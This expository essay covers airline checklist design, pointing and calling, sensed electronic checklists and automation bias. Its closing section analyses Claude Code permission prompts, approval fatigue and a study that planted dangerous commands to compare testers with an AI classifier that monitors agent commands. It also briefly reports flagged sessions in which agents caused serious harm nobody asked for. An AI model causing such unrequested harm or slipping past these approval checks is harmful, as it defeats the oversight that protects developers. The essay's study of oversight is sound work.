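The first of the revised guidelines is that a reply should give the item's state or value, such as "altimeters 30.10", and not just "set" or "checked". The example for this guideline comes from a pilot's report to NASA. Late one night, a tired and rushed crew had left their landing speed in the autopilot's speed window and on a marker on the airspeed dial. When they reached the airspeed on the checklist, they saw the markers in a normal arrangement, and one of them replied "checked and set". They noticed the mistake only during the take-off roll. The pilot wanted replies that state what the crew sees, and pointed out that a number takes no longer to say than "checked and set".

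These pilots did look at the dial, but they could say "set" as soon as it looked familiar. Reporting a speed would have required them to read the dial. Degani and Wiener thought that saying the take-off speeds aloud would also help pilots prepare mentally for take-off. The other pilot can also compare the spoken number with the planned figure.

How well this works depends on how much the value varies. An altimeter calculates height from air pressure, so pilots must set it to the local pressure, which changes with the weather. The "30.10" is that pressure in inches of mercury. Suppose, to simplify, that the setting is equally likely to be any of 50 values. A pilot who recites the same number every day will be right on one flight in 50, and colleagues will soon notice. If the flaps are set to fifteen on 95 flights out of 100, a pilot who always says "fifteen" will be right on those 95, and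 nobody will hear anything odd.

The first officer at Dallas replied as the guideline recommends. "Fifteen, fifteen, green light" reports two values and the state of a light, but all three were false. Spoken values therefore give the least protection for items that are nearly always in the same position, which are also the most exposed to expectation bias.

Even when the value varies, a pilot can sometimes give it without looking at the instrument. Crews get the local pressure from a controller or a weather message, so a pilot can repeat the number from memory while the altimeter still shows the old one. A better reply is a value the pilot can find only on the instrument. For the pressurization check after take-off, Dismukes and Berman suggest "differential 2.0", or whatever the gauge shows. The differential is the difference between cabin and outside air pressure. It changes as the aircraft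 climbs, and nobody gives the crew the figure in advance. Few checklist items have a reading like this, though, and some, such as the flap lever, have none.

Pilots also have to use the new reply. Berman saw some say "set" where the airline's procedure required a number. He and Dismukes counted these cases together with skipped and incomplete items, so their figures do not show how common this was.

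### One component per item

A single reply often covers several controls. On one checklist in the 2010 study, the challenge "hydraulics" had the reply "checked and on". Pilots were supposed to check the gauges on the forward panel and then the pump switches overhead, but some checked only the switches. Dismukes and Berman recommend giving each component its own line where practical. Otherwise, the reply should name each component, as in "gauges checked and switches on".

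Another airline's after-take-off checklist had the line "pressurization – checked", which covered four switches and two indicators. The response "set" on Helios 522 had the same weakness, as it stood for eight items. During the study, the airline changed the line to "bleeds and packs – on and auto". Bleeds supply air from the engines, and packs are the air-conditioning units. Dismukes and Berman thought the new line was more specific but still did not direct pilots to everything they had to verify. They proposed one line for the bleeds and packs and another for the pressurization itself.

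Every split makes the list longer, and they acknowledged that a longer list increases the risk of missing an item. Burian describes the same dilemma in emergency lists, where more detail leaves a stressed crew less to remember but takes longer to read.

### Order, interruptions and endings

Degani and Wiener wanted the most critical items at the start of each checklist. A captain usually calls for a checklist at a quiet moment, so the crew is very likely to complete the first item, but the chance that something has interrupted them grows with each item after it. At Dallas, the flaps were in the last part of the taxi checklist, and the crew reached them just as the controller was sending them onto the runway. Degani and Wiener said that putting critical items first should usually take precedence over following the order of the cockpit panels. They also wanted crews to finish the taxi checklist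 as near the gate as possible.

There is also a good argument for checking critical items late, because a crew that checks the flaps early may have to reset them when the runway or the aircraft's weight changes. In 1969, after the Pan American crash in Alaska, the NTSB recommended that every airline's checklist remind the crew of all critical items immediately before take-off. Degani and Wiener suggested, as a compromise, checking items such as the flaps and trim early and again before take-off. They limited this to a very few items, because crews may take an item less seriously if they have to check it several times. They acknowledged that repeating items conflicts with keeping the list short.

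Some checklist items depend on people outside the cockpit, and crews can reach those items before the outside work is done. In Denver, one crew came to the fuel item before anyone had fueled the aircraft. They put it off, finished the rest of the list and took off. About ten minutes later, the second officer noticed that they had never received the fuel, and they turned back. According to the report to NASA, the fuel was not yet on board when crews finished that checklist on about 75% of the airline's departures from Denver. Crews therefore usually had to put the item off, and a paper card cannot remind them to return to it. The guideline is to place such items at the point where the outside work is normally complete.

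Interruptions create a similar problem because pilots have to remember where they stopped. Several airlines told crews to call out "hold on" and the name of the item, but most of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they very rarely did. Some kept a thumb beside the current line instead. This works for a short pause, but the lines are often too close together for a thumb to mark one precisely, and the pilot can't put the card down without losing the place.

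One US airline required crews to restart a checklist from the beginning if it was put on hold. Crews then don't have to remember where they stopped, but Degani and Wiener considered this reasonable only for fairly short lists. A crew interrupted halfway through a 50-item list would have to repeat 25 items. If the crew is already late, it has an obvious reason to guess where it stopped instead of starting over.

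Dismukes and Berman advise pilots to pause before dealing with an interruption and decide when and where they will resume. They also recommend visible reminders, but they found that a reminder can fail for the same reason as a checklist. Several pilots switched on the taxi light when they were cleared to land, so that they could later confirm they had clearance. Only one habitually looked at the switch at a fixed point, 500 feet above the ground.

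The last line of the list should be the call that the checklist is complete. Printing the call on the card gives pilots a cue to make it, although they can also say "complete" from habit. In Chicago, a crew running late had not finished the before-start list when a mechanic called for them to push back from the gate. They realized this after starting the engines, when the mechanic had trouble disconnecting the tow bar and asked whether a hydraulic system was under pressure. He was not hurt. The pilot who reported the incident began leaving the card on top of the radar screen, where it was obviously out of place, until the list was finished.

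### Fifty items or thirteen

One airline's Boeing 757 checklists had 50 items for the period from engine start to just before take-off, while another's had 13, even after Degani and Wiener excluded items unique to one airline. They attributed the difference to how far each airline relied on the aircraft's computers. Boeing advised listing only steps whose omission would directly harm the flight, and leaving out anything the computers would report to the crew.

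We can estimate how much a longer list raises the chance of skipping an item. Degani and Wiener quote Alan Swain and Henry Guttman's estimates for operators of nuclear power plants. The chance of skipping any one item was 1 in 100 when operators had no way to mark off completed items and 3 in 1,000 when they did. If that chance is *p* and the items are independent, the chance of skipping at least one of *n* items is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 50-item list at 1 in 100, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

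| Chance of skipping each item | At least one skipped out of 50 | At least one skipped out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, no check-off mark | 39% | 12% |
| 3 in 1,000, with a check-off mark | 14% | 4% |

On these figures, a check-off mark helps about as much as cutting the list from 50 items to 13. Electronic checklists provide this mark automatically.

The calculation assumes that skipping one item doesn't affect the chance of skipping another. In practice, an interruption can make a crew miss several neighboring items at once. If the average number of skipped items stayed the same, crews would then skip something on fewer flights but miss more items on each of those flights. The calculation also uses the same chance of skipping each item for both lists, whereas Swain and Guttman thought people might be more likely to overlook any given item as a list grows. If so, the table understates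 the disadvantage of the long list.

The estimates come from nuclear plants, but they look roughly right for pilots. On 60 flights, Berman recorded 42 items that crews had omitted, left incomplete or done wrongly, which is 0.7 per flight. One airline's lists had 197 challenges and responses, which would make about 98 lines. At 1 in 100, a crew would skip about one line per flight, and at 3 in 1,000 about 0.3. Crews must have skipped fewer than 0.7 lines per flight, because Berman's 42 cases include other mistakes. Dismukes and Berman also found that phases of flight with more items to check had more checklist deviations, in about the same proportion, as one would expect if the rate per item were fairly constant.

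A skipped line usually does no harm, since the pilots have nearly always set the control already. The long list still has a strong case if we judge lists by how often a control stays unset. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew forgets each of the 50 items in the flow once in 1,000 flights, and then fails to catch a forgotten item on the checklist one time in 100. With all 50 items on the list, one will stay unset about once in 2,000 flights. If the airline removes 37 items from the list, nobody checks those a second time, and one of them will stay unset about once in 27 flights.

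Boeing answers that the 37 items are either harmless or covered by the computers. Airlines that kept longer lists replied that computers also fail, and opponents of relying on computers could cite Detroit and Dallas, where the take-off warnings did not sound.

The case for the short list is that crews may check the 13 critical items more carefully without the 37 minor ones. Suppose that a crew with a 50-item list tends to recite it instead of checking properly, and so misses half of all unset items. One of the critical 13 will then stay unset about once in 150 flights. If the crew checks a short list properly and misses only one unset item in 100, this will happen about once in 7,700 flights. An improvement that large could easily be worth losing the second check on the 37 minor items.

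Nobody has measured whether shortening a list improves checking this much. Degani and Wiener wrote that a minimal list's success is hard to measure in everyday flying, and even harder to defend after an accident. They saw problems with both long and short lists. Pilots with long lists tended to set switches as they read them out, which lost the second check. But two of the six 757 crews they watched skipped their checklists for most of a flight, and Degani and Wiener thought that airline's list was so short that it invited crews to memorize it.

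The right length may also depend on how often crews use the list. In Degani and Wiener's interviews, pilots on long routes, who ran the lists once or twice a day, objected less to long lists than pilots on short routes. They flew far out over oceans, with few places to land, and saw the list as perhaps their last chance to make sure everything was right.

Lists also tend to grow for other reasons. On one airline's 757s, lowering the landing gear automatically switched on the "no smoking" sign, which told the flight attendants to prepare for landing. After two landings with attendants still standing in the aisle, the FAA's inspector required the pilots to operate the sign by hand and added it to the before-landing checklist. This gave the pilots another task at one of their busiest moments. Degani and Wiener warned against using the checklist as a "dumping site" for such problems, because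 each addition can make the whole list seem less important. They also noted that an airline's lawyers would always want to include a doubtful item.

### Pointing and calling

Degani and Wiener recommended in 1990 that pilots touch each control or display as they check it, and in 1993 they added pointing as an alternative. They reasoned that the hand leads the eyes to the right item and keeps them from wandering. Japanese railway workers have long pointed at the thing they are checking and said its state aloud, a method they call *yubisashi kosho*, or "pointing and calling". In *Pointing and Calling*, a Japanese railway worker describes learning the method's value from a one-minute mistake that would have sent a train out early if the driver had not noticed.

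The best-known evidence comes from a 1994 experiment by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute. Workers did a simple task with no precautions, with pointing alone, with calling alone, or with both. EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, reports that workers made 2.38 errors per 100 actions without precautions and 0.38 when they both pointed and called, 84% fewer. Pointing or calling alone also reduced errors significantly, but by less.

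Airline pilots should not expect the same reduction. The workers were following an instruction they had just received, on a task where errors were fairly common, whereas a pilot has made the same check thousands of times and almost always finds the item correctly set.

To examine why the method works, Shigemori, Sato and colleagues (2013), in *Human error prevention effect of point and call check*, ran five experiments on five possible benefits, including that pointing brings the eyes to the target faster and that the method strengthens memory. They reported support for all five. The researchers came from Rikkyo University and the same railway institute as the 1994 experiment, so their results are not a fully independent confirmation of it.

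In a bachelor's thesis, *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, Kajita (2017) tested pointing and calling under time pressure. In the first experiment, people checked whether items matched, and those who pointed and called made fewer errors even when rushed. This suggests that the method does more than slow people down. But the task also involved some searching, which pointing may have made easier. The method did not improve memory.

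Pointing does seem to direct the eyes. In another Japanese experiment, researchers tracked people's gaze during a task so easy that they could answer correctly without looking closely. Pointing brought their gaze to the target more reliably and kept it there longer. On the last trial, the researchers showed a triangle with a small gap at one corner. Three of the ten people who pointed noticed the gap, compared with two of the ten who did not point. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, but it gives no evidence that pointing helps people see something they do not expect. Dismukes and Berman suggested that the captain who answered "on" when a valve was off may have looked at the switch without seeing its position. If so, pointing at it might not have prevented the mistake.

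Some pilots already point to what they are checking. Berman watched a first officer point carefully to each item on the overhead panel while reading out the after-start checklist, which drew both pilots' attention to the switches. Some airlines also use a procedure called "point and shoot" when changing the altitude at which the autopilot will level off. One pilot points to the new figure and the other confirms it aloud, and at some airlines the second pilot points too. Dismukes and Berman thought this made pilots less likely to look without seeing, but they had no data comparing error rates with and without it.

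Pointing can also become a reflex. In a second experiment, Kajita recorded pointing, calling and looking separately during the task. People responded faster under time pressure, so they may have shortened each step, and they did not seem to be paying attention to pointing. The pilots who touched the checklist card but recited the list from memory had likewise kept the gesture but stopped reading.

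Railway companies try to prevent this by teaching workers why the method helps. Shigemori, Sato and Masuda (2012), in *Experience-based PC Learning System for Human Error Prevention by Point-and-Call Checks*, describe software that lets train drivers and conductors experience each of the method's five benefits. Trainees were more convinced afterwards that the method works, but the evaluation measured their opinions, not their errors, so it can't show whether they checked any better or for how long. Researchers would have to compare experienced workers who point with experienced workers who don't, on a task with rare errors, to find out whether pointing still helps after years of routine.

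Even a habitual gesture has a practical advantage over a glance because other people can see it. A captain can tell at once when a first officer has not pointed to the flap gauge, but cannot tell whether the first officer has read it.

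## Checklists that sense the aircraft: simulator tests and the Boeing 777

A sensor can detect the position of the flaps without anyone having to look, point or answer. Moving from a paper card to a checklist that uses such sensors takes two separate changes. One puts the items on a screen that tracks what the crew has finished. The other connects the screen to the aircraft, so that it can mark some items as finished without a pilot confirming them.

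### From paper to sensors

A paper card looks the same whether the crew has completed every line or none. The FAA's *Give E-Checklists an A+* (2023) describes a crew that reaches the take-off checklist before discovering that it never finished the taxi checklist and that the flaps are still up. Simulator instructors like to set up such situations because workload, time pressure and distraction together can catch out even the best crews.

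An on-screen checklist that records finished items keeps pilots from losing their place, but it still relies on the pilot to confirm that each item is done. Nicholls and Leathley (2000), in *The Development of Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use*, call such a list "stand-alone" because it responds only to the crew. A "sensed" list also receives signals from the cockpit switches or the aircraft's systems.

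Nicholls and Leathley did the research behind CAP 708, the British guide to electronic checklists, and found it harder to give firm rules for screens than for paper. User trials can easily show which typeface is more legible. It is much harder to establish how a pilot should return to an earlier item, because the answer depends on the rest of the cockpit, the pilot's training and the workload at the time. The researchers therefore set out general principles and let airlines weigh the options.

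They also wanted normal and emergency lists to work alike, so that a crew under stress would not face an unfamiliar method. For the same reason, pilots who had to fall back on paper should not have to change how they worked. A sensed list makes this harder, because pilots using paper must check for themselves what the sensors had been checking.

### One item on the Boeing 777

Boeing began work on an electronic checklist after accident research in the 1980s showed how often checklist errors played a part. The 777's version gained its certification in 1996. By 2001, according to Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, 27 operators were flying 320 of the aircraft, all with the electronic list, and about 7,000 pilots had trained on it. Boorman worked for Boeing on the cockpit. He uses the line "flaps – set" on a taxi checklist to show what the system does:

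1. A pilot opens the checklist display, which always shows the next normal checklist in the sequence. A crew that has skipped the taxi checklist will see that list and not the one after it.
2. A box marks the first line that is still incomplete.
3. When the flaps and slats are in the planned take-off position, the line turns green and the box moves on. The pilots don't have to press anything.
4. If they are in any other position, the line stays incomplete whatever the pilots say, and the message "checklist complete" does not appear.

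No sensor can tell whether the pilots have held their take-off briefing, so a pilot has to complete that line by clicking it with a cursor. Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, call sensed items "closed loop" and the others "open loop". On the Boeing 787's list, open-loop lines have a grey box in front of them. The click is no better proof that an item was done than a spoken "set". Pilots can also override a line, although the general advice is not to.

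If the crew has done its flow properly, the sensed lines are already complete when the list appears. The pilots therefore see the result of the check before they look at the control, much like a nurse who hears a colleague's calculated dose before working it out. But unlike the colleague's calculation, the sensor's reading isn't influenced by memories of other days or expectations about where the flaps should be.

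A sensed line also shows only what its sensor measures. Boorman describes the 777 as sensing the position of many switches and selectors. A line that turns green based on the position of a switch, such as the landing gear handle, doesn't prove that the system it controls responded.

Boorman lists 15 kinds of error that crews make with paper checklists. Six of them show how much protection comes from the screen's memory and how much from its sensors:

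| Error | Screen without sensors | 777 list |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a line | prevented | prevented |
| Losing the place after an interruption | prevented | prevented |
| Skipping a whole list, then opening the next | missed list appears | missed list appears |
| Moving the wrong switch | no protection | sensed line stays incomplete |
| Confirming an item that is not done | no protection | sensed line stays incomplete |
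| Running no list at all | no protection | no protection until a pilot opens the display |

A checklist like the 777's targets answers given without looking and items omitted or done wrongly, which together made up 44% of the checklist deviations that Dismukes and Berman counted. It would prevent a smaller share than that, because some of those items have no sensor. It does much less to prevent skipped flows, the most common deviation.

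### Boeing's estimate of accidents prevented

Boorman tried to estimate how many past accidents an electronic checklist would have prevented. He and a colleague who taught pilots to fly the 777 searched for accidents between late 1978 and 2001 involving Western-built jets with at least 100 seats, or cargo aircraft of similar size. They left out aircraft with three-person crews, such as the Boeing 727 at Dallas, because they had no experience of how such a crew would use an electronic checklist. After first looking at several hundred accidents, they studied 81 closely.

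For each accident, they estimated the probability that the crew had made a checklist error. They used 1 if the report clearly documented one, between 0.40 and 0.75 if an error was probable, and 0 if another explanation was just as plausible. They then estimated the probability that an electronic checklist would have prevented the accident, and multiplied the two probabilities to get that accident's contribution to the total. For example, if the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5, they counted 0.3 of an accident.

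| Type of electronic checklist | Accidents prevented, of 81 |
|---|---|
| No sensed items and no link to the aircraft's alerts | 8.3 |
| As on the 777 | 15.2 |
| As on the 777, with an alert for an unfinished take-off or landing list | 19.5 |

Of the designs compared, only the 777's list existed. On these estimates, a screen that just records what the crew has done provides more than half of that list's benefit. Connecting the list to the aircraft prevents the remaining 6.9 accidents. The connection allows the list to sense some items, but it also brings up the right emergency checklist when a system fails, so the figures don't show the effect of sensing alone. The alert would prevent another 4.3 accidents by catching crews that never open the list.

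One of Boorman's examples does not depend on sensors. In 1996 the captain of a DC-9 approaching Houston skipped the line for the hydraulic pumps, and neither the flaps nor the landing gear extended normally. The crew did not run the landing checklist and landed with the wheels up, though everyone got out safely. Boorman argues that the box would have stopped the captain from skipping the line.

He also thinks an electronic checklist would very probably have prevented the Detroit crash. When the first officer turned to the before-takeoff items, the 777's display would have shown him the skipped taxi checklist instead, with the flaps line incomplete. But he would have had to open the display to see this. If he had recited the items from memory, he would have seen nothing unusual.

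Boorman acknowledges that the two analysts, as Boeing employees involved with the product, "were not unbiased". They knew how each flight had ended, and nobody had tested their probabilities by experiment. They also worked together, so we can't tell whether two other people would have reached similar figures. Boorman adds that he had no comparable estimates for other remedies, such as better crew training. But he thought the search had missed some accidents involving checklist errors, so the number of preventable accidents could be higher.

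A more basic limitation of the method is that the analysts replaced the paper list but assumed that the pilots would otherwise have behaved the same way. An accident could therefore add to the total or leave it unchanged, but not reduce it. If pilots with an electronic list look at their instruments less, they may have accidents that crews with paper would have avoided, and these would not appear in a study of accidents that happened with paper lists.

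### Two NASA simulator experiments

NASA researchers Degani and Palmer (1991) had already looked for such a change in behavior in *Electronic checklists*, which compared three checklists in a flight simulator at the Ames Research Center. Twelve crews from one major airline flew a routine short-haul trip of four legs. One checklist was on paper, and the other two were electronic and sensed the state of the aircraft. The "manual-sensed" list required the crew to acknowledge each item as complete. The "automatic-sensed" list marked completed items without acknowledgement, as the 777's later did.

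Degani and Palmer reported evidence of a "potential down-side" to an electronic checklist that fully duplicates the crew's work. Such a list backs up both what the pilots do and how they check it. If the pilots check less as a result, the list replaces part of the old protection instead of adding to it. Requiring an acknowledgement is one way to keep them involved, but it helps only if they look at the control before pressing the button.

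The experiment was small. If the researchers divided the crews equally among the three checklists, four crews used each one, so a single crew would change a result by 25 percentage points.

In a related experiment, reported in *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave crews an emergency that involved shutting down an engine. They compared two types of electronic checklist with paper, and crews acting from memory with crews following a checklist. Their results suggested that crews gather less information when the procedure is more automatic, and that this may lead to dangerous errors.

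They used "more automatic" to mean two different things: asking the crew to carry out the steps from memory, and giving them a checklist that encouraged them to rely on the system state it displayed instead of the system's own instruments. A well-practiced memory and a green line both let the crew proceed without consulting the engine's instruments.

Aviation Today gives figures that appear to come from this experiment. In them, 25% of crews with the paper checklist shut down an engine, compared with 75% of those with the automatic sensing equipment. If each group had four crews, that is one crew compared with three. This is weak evidence by itself, because if four of the eight crews shut down an engine, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in this direction, about 24% of the time.

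### The cost of an aid that is usually right

Skitka's experiment measured the effect on a larger sample of 80 students, half of whom had an automated aid. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, or 65%, although researchers had warned them that the aid could be wrong. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

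Skitka's averages show how the benefits and costs add up:

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Said nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a false instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The last figure for false instructions follows from the other averages. Students without the aid received no instructions, so they could not follow any wrongly.

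With the aid, students made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the other 12. Per event, a failure of the aid did about four times as much harm as a correct announcement did good. If students relied on the aid equally, however often it failed, it would help overall as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. This figure is rough, partly because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as correct, even the wrong button.

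Aircraft sensors should do far better than that, so using them should mean fewer errors in total. But that total treats every event as equally important, and a checklist exists for the rare flight on which something is wrong. The students' results suggest that on such a flight, people with an aid are much worse at noticing a problem the aid has missed.

The students depended on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Skitka found that those who thought of the aid as taking over responsibility for a task tended to make more errors. The aid also did not free their attention for other work. Students who had it kept the moving target centered no better than students without it, and the two groups rated the tasks as equally difficult.

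The students had only a few minutes' practice, and their aid issued prompts instead of marking a checklist, so their error rates don't apply to pilots. But professional pilots show the same tendency. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a cockpit much like that of a Boeing 747-400. During the flights, the alert display showed a false engine fire warning. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire, but nearly all of them shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

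Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, gave students and commercial pilots simulated flight tasks with automated aids. In both groups, those who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify that it was working correctly, and they made fewer errors. The study compared people who reported this feeling with people who did not. Careful people may both feel more accountable and check more, so an airline could not assume that telling pilots they are accountable would have the same effect.

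### Is a sensor better than a pilot's look?

Boorman writes that the 777's checklist was meant mainly to prevent the errors crews made with paper, and so had to "absolutely avoid" introducing new ones. He reports that it had consistently prevented errors in five years of airline service and more than six of training, which he regards as validating the design "practically if not scientifically". The instructors and airlines who reported this could see when a line stayed incomplete until the pilot set the control, but could rarely have seen a pilot fail to look at a control that was already set correctly.

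The case for sensing does not depend on pilots continuing to look, though. Their look was often missing with paper as well, and a sensor replaces a recited answer with a measurement. The earlier invented example, in which a crew forgets to set an item once in 1,000 flights, can be extended to sensors:

| Check | Unset items it misses | Item stays unset |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, pilot looks carefully | 1 in 100 | once in 100,000 flights |
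| Paper, pilot often answers from memory | 1 in 2 | once in 2,000 flights |
| Unreliable sensor, pilot never looks | 3 in 100 | once in 33,000 flights |
| Reliable sensor, pilot never looks | 1 in 10,000 | once in 10 million flights |

Even the unreliable sensor does much better than the recited check, but worse than the careful check. Its 3% is about the share of Boeing 727s in which inspectors found anomalies in the take-off warning after the Dallas crash. Almost any sensor therefore helps if pilots were only reciting the list. If they were actually checking, sensing helps only when the sensor is very good or the pilots keep looking.

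The calculation also assumes that the sensor fails independently of whatever caused the crew's mistake. A mechanic who leaves a system in the wrong state might also leave its sensor disconnected. Both pilots also see the same green line, so a false one can mislead them both.

The NASA engine experiment doesn't contradict Boorman's estimate, because they concern different tasks. On a normal checklist, the right flap position is known in advance, and a sensor can check the actual position against it. In an emergency, the crew first has to decide what is wrong. A sensed line can confirm that the pilots have shut down an engine, but not that shutting it down was the right decision. Sensing therefore suits normal checklists better, provided that somebody has entered the right target. One crew reported to NASA that they had agreed on flaps 5 and then set flaps 1 from habit. A sensed checklist would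 have shown them an incomplete line if they had entered 5 as the planned setting, but a green line if they had entered 1.

### A list that moves the switches itself

On the 777, the pilots still set the controls, and the checklist only senses the result. In a 2021 experiment, Linskens and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested a design in which the computer also carries out the sensed items on emergency checklists. They compared it with a reproduction of the Boeing 787's checklist, using a touchscreen simulator that combined the systems of a Boeing 737 with displays from the 787. Fourteen airline pilots took part, and the researchers analyzed the results of 12, six with each checklist.

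The pilot presses a button to start the automation and can stop it at any time. The computer then carries out the sensed steps, which the short version of the checklist leaves out. The short checklist keeps the steps that have no sensor, as well as steps that normally need both pilots' agreement, involve a switch under a protective guard, or can be reversed only by a mechanic. The computer could have carried out many of these steps, but the researchers reserved them for the pilot because of their consequences.

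Each pilot dealt with an electrical failure, which brought up 12 checklists, and a hydraulic leak, which had only one substantial checklist. They answered radio messages and decided where to land, but did not have to fly the aircraft.

| Median result | 787 list | Automated list |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on checklists, electrical failure | 729 seconds | 501 seconds |
| Time spent on checklists, hydraulic leak | 322 seconds | 187 seconds |
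| Time to choose an airport, electrical failure | 475 seconds | 233 seconds |
| Time to choose an airport, hydraulic leak | 329 seconds | 158 seconds |

The automated list cut the time spent on checklists by 31% for the electrical failure and 42% for the leak. Linskens and colleagues report both reductions as statistically significant, with p-values of 0.033 and 0.046. These values match a one-sided test, which tests only whether automation is faster. A two-sided test would roughly double them and put both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The pilots with the automated list were also younger (35 on average, against 44) and had fewer flying hours. Some saving was almost inevitable because the researchers assumed the computer could move each switch in half a second.

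A faster decision is not necessarily a better one. After the electrical failure, the nearest airport offered only an area navigation approach, which some airlines did not allow with that failure. Although automation saved time, no pilot in either group considered whether the approach was still permitted, not even those whose own airlines prohibited it.

Linskens and colleagues had expected the automated list to reduce workload, but the pilots' ratings showed no significant difference in workload or in situation awareness, meaning how well they felt they understood what was going on. The median awareness ratings were lower with the automated list in both scenarios (15 against 18.5, and 16.5 against 21). With six pilots in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of awareness. The researchers did not examine automation bias, complacency or the decline of skills.

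The designers had deliberately shown as little as possible, expecting the pilots to work out from context which switches the computer had moved. Most pilots were reasonably confident that they knew, but all wanted more feedback about what the automation had done.

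## Approving an AI agent's commands: the Claude Code permission prompts

Unlike the computer in the Delft experiment, which carried out steps fixed in advance by a checklist, a coding agent chooses its own steps. It combines a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands on the developer's own computer, and it sometimes runs hundreds of commands to complete a programming task. Most of these agents can wait for the developer's approval before taking a risky action. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from such prompts. By comparison, a pilot on short routes runs the normal checklists three to ten times a day.

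### What the user sees

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent may read the project's files freely. It needs permission to edit files, fetch most web pages or run any command outside a built-in list of harmless ones. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, part of the product's documentation, includes an example of the prompt. Its title is "Bash command", after the program that runs typed commands. Below that come a short description, "Run the test suite", the command itself, "npm test", and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can choose from four answers:

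- Yes.
- Yes, and don't ask again for commands that start with "npm test".
- Yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews commands instead of the user.
- No.

Three of the four answers run the command, and two of those also lead to fewer prompts later. "Don't ask again" creates a permanent rule for that project. "No" normally stops the agent, unless the user adds a comment explaining the refusal.

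The permission prompt is like a cockpit checklist challenge that the user answers with only "set". The user can give that reply without reading the command, and no second person hears it. The check is also harder than looking at a flap lever, because no checklist gives the right answer. The user has to work out what the command would do and whether the task calls for it.

### Approved commands and rejected plans

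Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of these prompts. Five months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had put the figure at 93%. The company sees such rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as the requests add up.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If, hypothetically, one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, since the agents may have improved while users stayed equally careful.

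Users' settings are clearer evidence that many want the prompts to stop. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. If both percentages refer to all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule allowed nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

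These users arranged not to be asked, rather than slipping into answering without looking. The FAA suspected taxiing crews of doing something similar by pulling the circuit breaker on a take-off warning that sounded falsely.

Claude Code can also write a plan and ask for approval before it starts changing files. Users reject 39% of these plans, which Anthropic offers as evidence that they scrutinize some requests more than others. But Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* words the rejection as "No, keep planning", after which the user tells the agent what to change. A developer who wants a different library or an extra step would pick this option without finding anything wrong with the plan. The 39% is therefore not the share of plans in which users caught a mistake, and it can't be compared with the 3% to measure vigilance.

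The figure does show that users don't approve everything the agent asks them to approve. A plan comes once, at the start of a task, is written in plain language, and covers choices on which a developer is likely to have an opinion. Any of these features could explain why people read it, and the figure can't separate their effects.

### One dangerous command per tester

Measuring scrutiny requires knowing which requests should be refused. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a dedicated environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each answer, and Anthropic compared the testers with the classifier, the AI model that reviews commands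 in auto mode.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people instead of tracking the same people over time. The testers who had answered many prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

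Fatigue within the session also explains only a small part of the failure. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, and would still have approved 874. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may have stopped reading such prompts long before the study.

Developers at work might do better or worse than the testers. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had no files to lose, less reason to read the prompts, and less sense of what looked out of place. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which tends to make people careful, and working developers may have answered thousands of prompts before.

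Planting one command per person gives a good estimate of the average refusal rate but doesn't show how individuals differ. Perhaps one tester in seven would refuse nearly every dangerous command, or every tester would refuse one command in seven. Only in the first case could an employer solve the problem by choosing reviewers well.

Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. The company had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of session in the two modes. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, designed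 both comparisons.

### What the person adds to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

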